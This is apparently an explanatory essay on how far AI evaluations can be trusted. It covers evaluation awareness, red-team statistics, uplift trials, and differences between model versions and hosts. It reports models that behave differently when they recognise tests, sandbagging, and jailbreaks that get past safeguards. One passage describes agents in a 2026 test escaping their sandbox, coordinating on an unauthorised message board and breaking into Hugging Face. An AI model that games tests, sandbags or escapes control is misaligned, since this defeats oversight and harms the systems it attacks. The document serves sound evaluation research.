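A model that underperforms only in tests has to distinguish them from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) recount early signs of it in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised tests of its alignment and understood their purpose.

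Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test, training a probe on its internal activity, or checking whether it behaves differently when told a situation is real. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied a range of such measures to 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights.

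The measure for sorting transcripts is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Training to follow instructions raised the figure by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

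Much of this apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which benchmark-style formatting was no longer a clue to their purpose, the best figure fell to 0.62, and several models that had done well dropped to about 0.5. Yet the models' internal activity held more information than their answers did. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 58% to 34% after the team reworded a set of questions about whether a model was under test, but a probe on the models' internal activity still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly.

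Only one of 15 correlations between six measures of evaluation awareness was statistically significant. If evaluation awareness were a single ability, models that did well on one measure should do well on the others. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could have missed moderate correlations. But the correlation between sorting transcripts and the format-controlled version of the same task was −0.18, which is hard to reconcile with a single strong ability. Calling a model "evaluation-aware" therefore means little without naming the measure used.

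The significant correlation, −0.79, was between how well models sorted transcripts and how much their behaviour changed under different descriptions of a harmful request. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less affected by the description. Models complied with 18% of harmful requests on average, 13% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12% when told that the situation was real, so they did not simply behave better when told about a test.

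A model can also recognise a test without holding back in it. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a preliminary study of one model with 8 billion weights, found an internal signal that distinguished test-like descriptions from others fairly well. The signal did not predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong, and changing the signal's strength did not affect this sandbagging.

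### Testing with awareness suppressed

Developers have begun to rerun tests while suppressing the internal signals that seem to represent "this is a test", and they report the results in system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests. Anthropic (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the investigations in its card for Claude Opus 4.6. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company says that suppressing the signals modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other tests.

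*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, describes a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. Cooperation with misuse rose again, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with the signals suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

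Anthropic offers two explanations for the rise in Opus 4.6's cooperation. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its ordinary test results imply. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would make the same check in real use and be just as cautious. The experiment alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because suppressing the signal would increase cooperation in either case.

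Researchers can at least check that the effect comes from the signal itself by comparing it with the effect of random changes to the model. Nayan and colleagues strengthened and weakened a signal in Llama 3.1 8B that separates tests from real use, and also made random changes of the same kind. Only changing the signal affected how often the model complied with harmful requests, by up to 7.5 points in either direction. But pushing the model towards "real use" made it safer, whereas Anthropic's models became less safe. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model behaves worse when it does not recognise a test.

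If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't change its behavior, that awareness may not affect how it behaves, or the intervention may have left some of the awareness in place. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that its intervention made the model mention tests less often but had much less effect on unstated awareness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down.

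Anthropic's comparisons mostly concern what models tend to do. In a capability test, suppressing the signals would be most informative if it raised the score. If the invented model went from solving 12 exercises to solving 30, and the new successes were genuine, the regulator would know that it can solve 30, whatever had caused the earlier failures. If the score stayed at 12, the regulator would learn much less, because the intervention might have missed the relevant signal or damaged the ability it was meant to reveal.

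## What does a red-team exercise establish?

Suppose the regulator also sends a red team to examine the model that solved 12 of the 40 security exercises. The team uses each answer to choose its next request. After three weeks, it reports that the model produced working malicious software in 30 of 2,000 attempts. Unlike a success rate on a benchmark, this 1.5% depends mostly on how the team spent its time.

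### A search that adapts

The same model can produce very different success rates depending on how many times the team repeats an attack that works. Suppose 1,970 attempts fail before the team finds a wording that works every time. If the team stops after using that wording once, the success rate is 0.05%. If it uses the wording 30 times, the rate is 1.5%, and if it uses it 2,030 times, the rate is 51%.

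None of these figures estimates how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Let h(x) be the chance that prompt x produces the harmful result, and π(x) the share of ordinary prompts that are x. The rate in ordinary use and the quantity a red team looks for are, respectively,

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,h(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x h(x)$$

A prompt that produces a harmful result 80% of the time, but makes up only one in ten million ordinary prompts, adds just 8 in 100 million to the rate of harmful results in ordinary use. Anyone who finds that prompt, or reads about it on a forum, can still get the harmful result 80% of the time.

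Researchers who automate the search for attacks usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on a list that an attack got the model to comply with. A request often counts as a success if any one of many attempts worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Some comparisons use rates that measure different things, and some of the rates are themselves poor measurements. For example, a model that complies with 40% of requests when the attacker has 25 attempts at each may well be more resistant than one that complies with 30% on the first attempt.

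### Finds and empty searches

A successful prompt proves that the behaviour is possible under the conditions in which the team obtained it, including the model version, safeguards, testers' access and number of attempts. The 1,970 earlier failures do not weaken this conclusion. But the team must rerun the prompt to learn how reliably it works. If the team tried 1,000 prompts once each, and each had a 1% chance of success, about ten would work and look like discoveries. Each of those ten would still fail 99% of the time when rerun. Even a 1% chance may matter if the harm is serious and an attacker can keep trying.

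A red-team exercise that finds no failures shows only that this team found none with the access and time it had. The 3/n rule doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate here, because the testers chose their prompts instead of drawing them at random. A skilled team looks where failures are likely, so its 2,000 attempts may be stronger evidence than 2,000 random ones, but they may also be much weaker evidence if everyone on the team pursued the same few ideas. As with failed evaluations, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the team was to find the behaviour if it was there. A developer could estimate this by planting known weaknesses for the team to find.

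### Ability and safeguards

If the model refuses to write malicious software, the regulator learns that the model's safeguards held against that request, but learns almost nothing about whether the model could have written the software. If the testers get past the refusal, they have shown that the safeguards can fail, but they have shown that the model can write malicious software only if the software works.

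Many published attacks would fail this second test, and their designers did not intend them to pass it. Feffer and colleagues, whose review of red-teaming is described below, note that researchers often ask models how to build a bomb, although related information is on Wikipedia.

When a red team gets a model to answer a question that many developers say their models should refuse, the result shows that a safeguard is brittle, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues explain in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). It does not show that the answer gives anyone a new ability.

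An attack can have a low success rate because the model refuses harmful requests or because it lacks the ability to carry them out. Huang and colleagues found that highly capable models refused more consistently, while weaker models often complied but were not capable enough to produce anything harmful. A regulator who sees only that an attack worked on 10% of requests cannot tell whether the model is capable and well guarded or simply incompetent.

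To separate the two, someone with the right expertise has to check the output, for instance by running the software on an isolated machine. Ahmad and colleagues report that scientists helped judge how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Testers can also use a version of the model without safeguards, although Ahmad and colleagues suggest that fully eliciting a model's abilities may require deeper access than red-teamers usually have.

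### How much exercises differ

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and six red-team exercises on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some teams were hand-picked experts, while others were crowdworkers, people attending a live event, or language models. Crowdworkers and event attendees spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two other exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release.

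The time available affected what testers looked for. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and harms that take longer to elicit may have gone untested. If a report lists no findings on biological weapons, the reader needs to know whether anyone with relevant training spent time testing for them.

All six exercises found harmful behaviour, including behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led the developer to withhold the model. If nearly every exercise finds something, then finding something does little to distinguish a dangerous model from a fairly safe one. It would be more useful to know how serious the behaviour was, how much work it took to produce and whether it could be repeated. But none of the exercises disclosed its full cost, and only three published specific examples, though one released all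 38,961 of its attacks.

Testers also disagree about what counts as harm. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that Feffer and colleagues regard as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. They conclude that red-teaming is valuable, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". Their six cases come from public reports, so they may miss more careful work that companies do not publish.

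### Noise in attacks and grading

Automated attacks are easier to repeat than a human search, but their results can be unreliable too. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) traces errors through the whole process, from the choice of harmful requests to the grading of answers. Commonly used test sets contain 100 to 500 requests, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar requests runs from 42% to 58%.

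Small technical choices also change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several set-ups that a careful researcher might use, varying details such as the conversation format, the characters the attack could use and the precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. In another set-up, without the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it was 47%. A developer who tested last year's model in one set-up and this year's in another could mistake the effect of the set-up for a change in safety.

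Most researchers have a program grade the answers, because human graders cost too much. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular grading programs on more than 5 million answers. The success rates from the two programs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The size of the disagreement varied even among four models derived from the same original.

Grading errors accumulate over many attempts, as lucky guesses do in pass@k. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that never produced anything harmful would appear to comply with 22% of requests after 25 attempts at each. Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of the answers, for example 100, for each new attack or defence.

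Other errors make models look safer than they are. Researchers often set the model to pick the most probable token every time, but commercial chatbots usually choose with some randomness, so they occasionally give a harmful answer that the test would miss. Beyer and colleagues accept that small, imperfect tests can still reveal large effects. An attack that works on nearly every request in a set of 50 clearly shows a weakness, though the same set is too small to show that a new model is ten percentage points safer than the old one.

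### When the model is stronger than its testers

A team's success also depends on how capable its members are compared with the model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the attackers so that they could measure both sides' capability on the same scale. They fine-tuned 22 models not to refuse the attacker role and tried them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests, using up to four methods and up to 25 attempts per request. For each pairing, the researchers took the success rate of the best method.

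Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test used to measure general capability, succeeded more often. The rank correlation between an attacker's score and its average success was above 0.84. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and rapidly once it exceeded that score.

To describe the pattern, Panfilov and colleagues converted percentages into log-odds, where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). With a for the attacker's score, t for the target's and S for the success rate, their median curve is

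$$\operatorname{logit}(S)=1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]-0.79$$

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. If a human red-teamer would score 89.8%, as Panfilov and colleagues assume, the formula predicts success on 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. An earlier version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, used two attack methods and more than 500 pairings. It obtained a similar curve, which would give 14% against the model that scores 95% and 4% against the one that scores 98%.

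The forecast for human testers is much less certain than the pattern among the models. The researchers obtained each target's slope by varying the attacker, but the forecast varies the target, so it depends on the assumption that a stronger target has the same effect as a weaker attacker. A curve fitted to one family of open models predicted success against leading commercial models well, which gives this assumption some support. But newer models may also have had better safety training, which could account for part of their resistance. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, probably because of how Meta trained them.

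A multiple-choice score is also a crude measure of a person's skill as a red-teamer. People can apply a trick that works on one request to another, and they have invented strategies that automated methods did not find. Small errors in the scores can change the forecast substantially, since a rise from 95% to 98% cuts predicted success by almost four-fifths.

If the pattern holds for people, a search that finds nothing will become harder to interpret as models improve. A falling success rate might mean the model is safer, or only that the testers can no longer keep up. This hardly matters to a regulator worried about human amateurs, since the amateurs would have fallen behind too. It matters a great deal if attackers can use a stronger model, because the release of a powerful open-weight model could suddenly end the red team's advantage over them. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend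 retesting existing systems after such a release.

They also expect automated red-teaming to replace much of the manual work. This would narrow the gap between tester and target, but evaluators would then have to consider whether the attacking model was sandbagging. The study measured only whether attackers got past safeguards. Testers weaker than a model may also struggle to judge its abilities, because they may not recognise a correct answer they could not have produced themselves.

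### A trial with novices

Even a correct and dangerous answer does not show that a person could use it, which is a question of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of uplift yet in a physical biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through tasks that together model how a virus can be made from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

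The participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each person belonged to. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Without the second group, the researchers might have concluded that AI had enabled four novices to do the work. A red-team exercise usually has no such comparison group.

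The numbers are too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they added after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or some harm, but a threefold benefit is unlikely.

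Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group typically finished about six days earlier. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This lead could matter outside the trial, where people might have more than eight weeks.

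By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, but they helped novices less than this might suggest. This may be partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes a beginner may not notice. Participants may also not have used the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

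Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It tested novices rather than trained biologists, and it used models from mid-2025. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and users may have become better at working with them. The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not give beginners a large advantage at the time, but it cannot establish that the same is true of current models.

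### The Hugging Face intrusion

Evidence of an ability can also come from an event that nobody planned as a measurement. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of comparable scale, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given exercises that were accidentally impossible, so a correct score would have recorded failures for agents that were helping to break into a real company. The intrusion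 is stronger evidence than a benchmark that these models could attack real systems, because it does not require generalising from artificial exercises. But hundreds of agents cooperated in it, so it does not show what one could do alone, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so it does not provide a success rate. It also did not test the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, which were not in place. A prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the activity, so applying the finding to a product requires evidence that the product's model has similar abilities.

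## Which version of the model does a result describe?

Companies often keep changing a model after evaluators have tested it. By the time a regulator reads that the model solved 12 of 40 security exercises, customers may be using a slightly different version under the same name.

### How the model in use can differ

| Version in use | How it differs from the version tested |
|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | The developer went on training after the test |
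| Version with refusal training | Evaluators tested a helpful-only model, but the public gets one that refuses some requests |
| Retrained copy | Someone repeated the training with another random seed, a number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights |
| Compressed copy | The company shrank the model to make it cheaper to run |
| Customer's fine-tune | A customer trained the model further on its own examples |
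| Silent update | The company replaced the model behind a name without announcing it |
| Copy on another host | Another company runs the published weights with its own settings, and perhaps its own changes |

A product can differ from the tested version in several ways at once. Later training tends to add ability, heavy compression tends to remove it, and fine-tuning may do either, so evaluators cannot assume that the tested version was the more capable one.

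A result for a helpful-only model is a cautious estimate of the released model's abilities only if the remaining training just taught it to refuse. If that training also improved the model's use of tools, someone who gets past the refusals may have a more capable model than the one the evaluators tested.

Updates also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, gives comparison figures for the latest live versions of GPT-4o and o1-mini. Its GPT-4o figures and those in an older document may therefore describe two different models with the same name.

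### What it means for a conclusion to be robust

Suppose the regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve 40% or more of such exercises. The tested model solved 30%, and the team concludes that it is below the threshold. The conclusion is robust over a stated set of variants if it holds for all of them or, in a weaker sense, for a stated share of them. Let V be the set, θ(v) the share of exercises that variant v would solve with good elicitation, and T the threshold. The strong and weak claims are, respectively,

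$$\max_{v\in V}\theta(v)<T \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{v\sim D}\big(\theta(v)<T\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

where D is the method of drawing variants from the set and α is the share allowed to reach the threshold. Both claims are empty until someone specifies the set. "Robust to fine-tuning" might refer to ten customers' versions or to anything that anyone could do with the weights.

Testing a random sample of variants can only support a claim about the share that is below the threshold. If the team draws 59 variants at random and all are below the threshold, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of the set is at or above it. With 20 variants, the bound is 14%. In a set of 10,000 fine-tuned copies, 5% would be 500 models. To show that every variant is below the threshold, the team must test them all or find an argument that covers the whole set. Testing them all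 is feasible if the company sells three versions.

The claim the regulator needs depends on who chooses the variant. If customers fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes, the share of variants above the threshold is informative. If an attacker has the weights and can make a thousand variants and keep the best, only the highest score matters. The sample must also come from the kind of variant the claim covers, since 59 copies with random noise in their weights provide little evidence about fine-tuned copies.

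Each variant's score is an estimate. A variant that would solve 45% of all such exercises has about a one in five chance of scoring below 40% on a set of 40. Some variants that scored below the threshold may therefore have a true solve rate above it.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

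It is tempting to conclude that further training had doubled the success rate, but the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test takes the 9 successes in 20 attempts as given and asks how unevenly chance would divide them between two equally capable checkpoints. The probability that k of the 9 successes go to the older checkpoint is

$$P(k)=\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}\bigg/\binom{20}{9}$$

If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6, in either direction, would still occur about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%.

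This does not show that the checkpoints are equal. The 95% intervals for their success rates run from 11% to 60% and from 31% to 83%, so the results are consistent with a large improvement or none. Counting only completed attacks also ignores partial progress. The older checkpoint averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts, so the seven it did not finish must have averaged about 18.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts at it, the totals for the two exercises are 3 completions against 9. An exact test that keeps the exercises separate gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

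The conditions seem to have been similar. AISI gave the older checkpoint a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt and used up to 100 million in the later experiments. But neither post states whether the prompts and scaffold stayed the same, so better elicitation could account for part of the gain.

Results from other tests make it more likely that the improvement was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and describes the version that Anthropic released to partners as much stronger than an early checkpoint. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the released version was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). The index includes AISI's simulated attacks, so it is not wholly independent of them.

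Whatever caused the change, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview could complete Cooling Tower, so a regulator who relied on the April result to rule out that ability would have been wrong. The April result was also weak evidence that the older checkpoint could not complete it, because that checkpoint might have succeeded with more attempts.

### Separating real differences from noise

With more than two checkpoints, evaluators can estimate how much of the variation in scores is real. Take an invented example in which a team tests five checkpoints, each on its own random set of 100 exercises, and they solve 40, 44, 47, 52 and 57. The mean is 48, and the variance of the scores is

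$$\frac{(-8)^2+(-4)^2+(-1)^2+4^2+9^2}{5-1}=44.5$$

squared percentage points. If all five checkpoints had the same true success rate of 48%, chance would still make their scores differ, with an expected variance of

$$100^2\times\frac{0.48\times0.52}{100}\approx 25$$

Variances from independent sources add, so real differences between the checkpoints account for about 19.5 squared points of the variance. That is a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, compared with 6.7 for the raw scores.

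Five checkpoints are too few to make this estimate reliable. Equally capable checkpoints would show a variance of 44.5 or more about 13% of the time, so the real spread might be zero. The order of the scores may be stronger evidence of a real difference than their spread. If the company saved the checkpoints in the order listed, each scored higher than the one before, which would happen by chance once in 120 times if they were equally capable.

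Giving every checkpoint the same exercises makes the comparison more precise, because no checkpoint can then score higher merely by getting an easier set. If the checkpoints that scored 44 and 52 were equally capable and had separate sets of exercises, a gap of 8 or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that both had the same 100 exercises, and that the later checkpoint solved 43 of the 44 that the earlier one solved, plus 9 others. Their results then differ on only 10 exercises, 9 of which were solved by the later checkpoint. If the two were equally capable, a split that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

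Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. For the average scores of models A and B,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar A)+\mathrm{Var}(\bar B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar A,\bar B)$$

The covariance between the two models' average scores is positive if the models tend to score low on the same questions, and zero if they answer separate random sets. When both averages have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, using the same questions halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) Scores from two checkpoints of one training run are probably more correlated than scores from two unrelated models, so using the same questions should reduce the variance more for the checkpoints.

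Some noise remains because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, and finds that it is usually larger when models answer the same questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise from varying answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if they answered different questions, by 8 points if they answered the same questions, and by 2 to 4 points if repeated answers were also averaged.

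Wang also uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per question, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging is a good way to find out which training method works better, but it is less useful to a regulator, who needs to know about the checkpoint the company will release rather than the average of several.

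Scores can differ only slightly between neighbouring checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They also trained 20 such models to study the effect of different starting weights and data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between the last checkpoints of one run generally also varied most from run to run. A developer can therefore identify unstable benchmarks from saved checkpoints, without training the model again.

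### Training the same model again

Even though a company releases only one set of weights, what other training runs would have produced matters when the claim is about a method, for instance that models of a certain size trained on certain data cannot find software flaws. A rival who follows the same method with a different random seed will get different weights, and perhaps different abilities.

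In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from 200 seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models able to handle the longer sums and others mostly failing, although only the seed differed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained one model of each size might have seen a sudden jump and concluded that the ability requires a certain size.

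Retraining a large language model dozens of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They trained 80 copies this way for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the text, some copies scored close to zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When questions made up more than a fifth of the text, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. With a version of the model three times as large, all the copies reached that level when questions made up only a tenth of the text.

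This experiment shows that chance can decide whether a small model learns to answer in the required form, but it is weaker evidence that chance decides what a large model knows. The split would have been easy to miss because the copies' overall training losses, the usual measure of training progress, formed a single smooth cluster.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten models trained in full from different seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million. The ability appeared abruptly, at different points in different runs. When the researchers copied the relevant attention patterns, which determine what parts of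 the text a model draws on, into the checkpoint just before the jump, they recovered most of the missing performance. A test of that earlier checkpoint would have shown that the model lacked an ability it gained soon afterwards.

*PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the original models in the same family, concludes, however, that language-model training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model's overall performance can be stable while a single skill appears in one run and not in another. Larger models can also be unstable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, and substantial variation remained when only the starting weights changed.

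Fine-tuning has the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that repeated its fine-tuning, changing only the random seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test, which was about 3.4 points either way. The project had been reporting differences too small for it to measure reliably.

Variants that score the same on one test may also differ on another. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, fine-tuned BERT with different seeds to produce 100 models that judge whether a product review is positive. All were similarly accurate on reviews of home and kitchen goods, but their accuracy differed on ten other categories, such as films. So two copies with equal scores on the 40 security exercises may not be equally good at attacking real software.

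No comparable set of retrained copies exists for the largest models. Zhao et al. and Baherwani et al. both found that larger models acquire a given ability more reliably, so the seed probably matters little for skills that leading models mastered long ago. It may matter more for abilities that only the newest models are beginning to show, which are often the ones that worry regulators.

### The same model on different hosts

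When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it through an endpoint, an online address to which customers send requests. Customers cannot see what is running there, and the company may compress the model, fine-tune it or add a hidden watermark to its text without telling anyone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. At 11 of the 31, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. The test detects any change in the distribution of answers, so it does not show that the 11 endpoints were less capable.

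*Token Arena* (2026) compared the accuracy of 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. Scores ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%. This range is weak evidence that any particular host had damaged the model, because the best and worst of 19 scores can differ this much by chance even if the endpoints are identical. Random variation with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, or two to three problems, would typically produce a gap of this size.

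A host that runs the correct weights may still get different results. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists legitimate choices that hosts usually leave undocumented, including how randomly the model picks its next token, penalties for repetition, default instructions and the software that runs the model. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference set-up may mistake one of these choices for a swapped model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) therefore measures externally visible differences between hosts, without claiming to test whether the weights are the same.

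A dishonest host can also hide a swap by making it only some of the time. Suppose it sends a share ρ of requests to a cheaper model. If the advertised model solves a share p of exercises and the cheaper one solves p′, the customer sees a success rate of

$$(1-\rho)\,p+\rho\,p'$$

If p is 30%, p′ is 10% and a tenth of requests are diverted, the rate is 28%. A test with 40 exercises, or even 400, could not distinguish this from 30%. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), users have no generally reliable software method for catching a determined host. The most robust remedy it identifies is special hardware that can certify which program is running, but the host must agree to use it. Evaluators of an open-weight model can avoid the problem by running the published weights themselves, but their result may not describe what a host's customers get.

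### What developers disclose about the version tested

A dispute over OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, shows how not knowing which version a company tested can confuse readers. The PDF of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, dated 5 December 2024, states that the evaluations covered the "full family" of o1 models and that the production model's figures might vary slightly. Some published scores were lower than those of o1-preview, the earlier trial version. This puzzled people who found the released model better.

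Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card mostly described a different model from the one OpenAI had released. He quotes a poster, apparently speaking for OpenAI, who explained that the company had run some tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive reply two days later.

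In the web version of the card, OpenAI names two checkpoints, one near-final and one released on 5 December. OpenAI used the released checkpoint for its own safety evaluations, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. External red-teaming and the tests for dangerous capabilities used the near-final checkpoint. If this account is accurate, Mowshowitz was right about the capability tests but wrong to think that the refusal scores came from a checkpoint other than the released one.

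OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied, because both checkpoints shared a base model and the later training had brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formats. This argument is reasonable for a test of factual knowledge but much weaker for practical exercises, where a model can fail by using a tool incorrectly. In findings on o1 that Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. Better instruction-following could turn many such failures into successes.

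The o3-mini card, published the following month, is more precise. OpenAI states that the results from red-teaming and from two persuasion studies with human participants came from a near-final checkpoint, and that all the others came from the final model.

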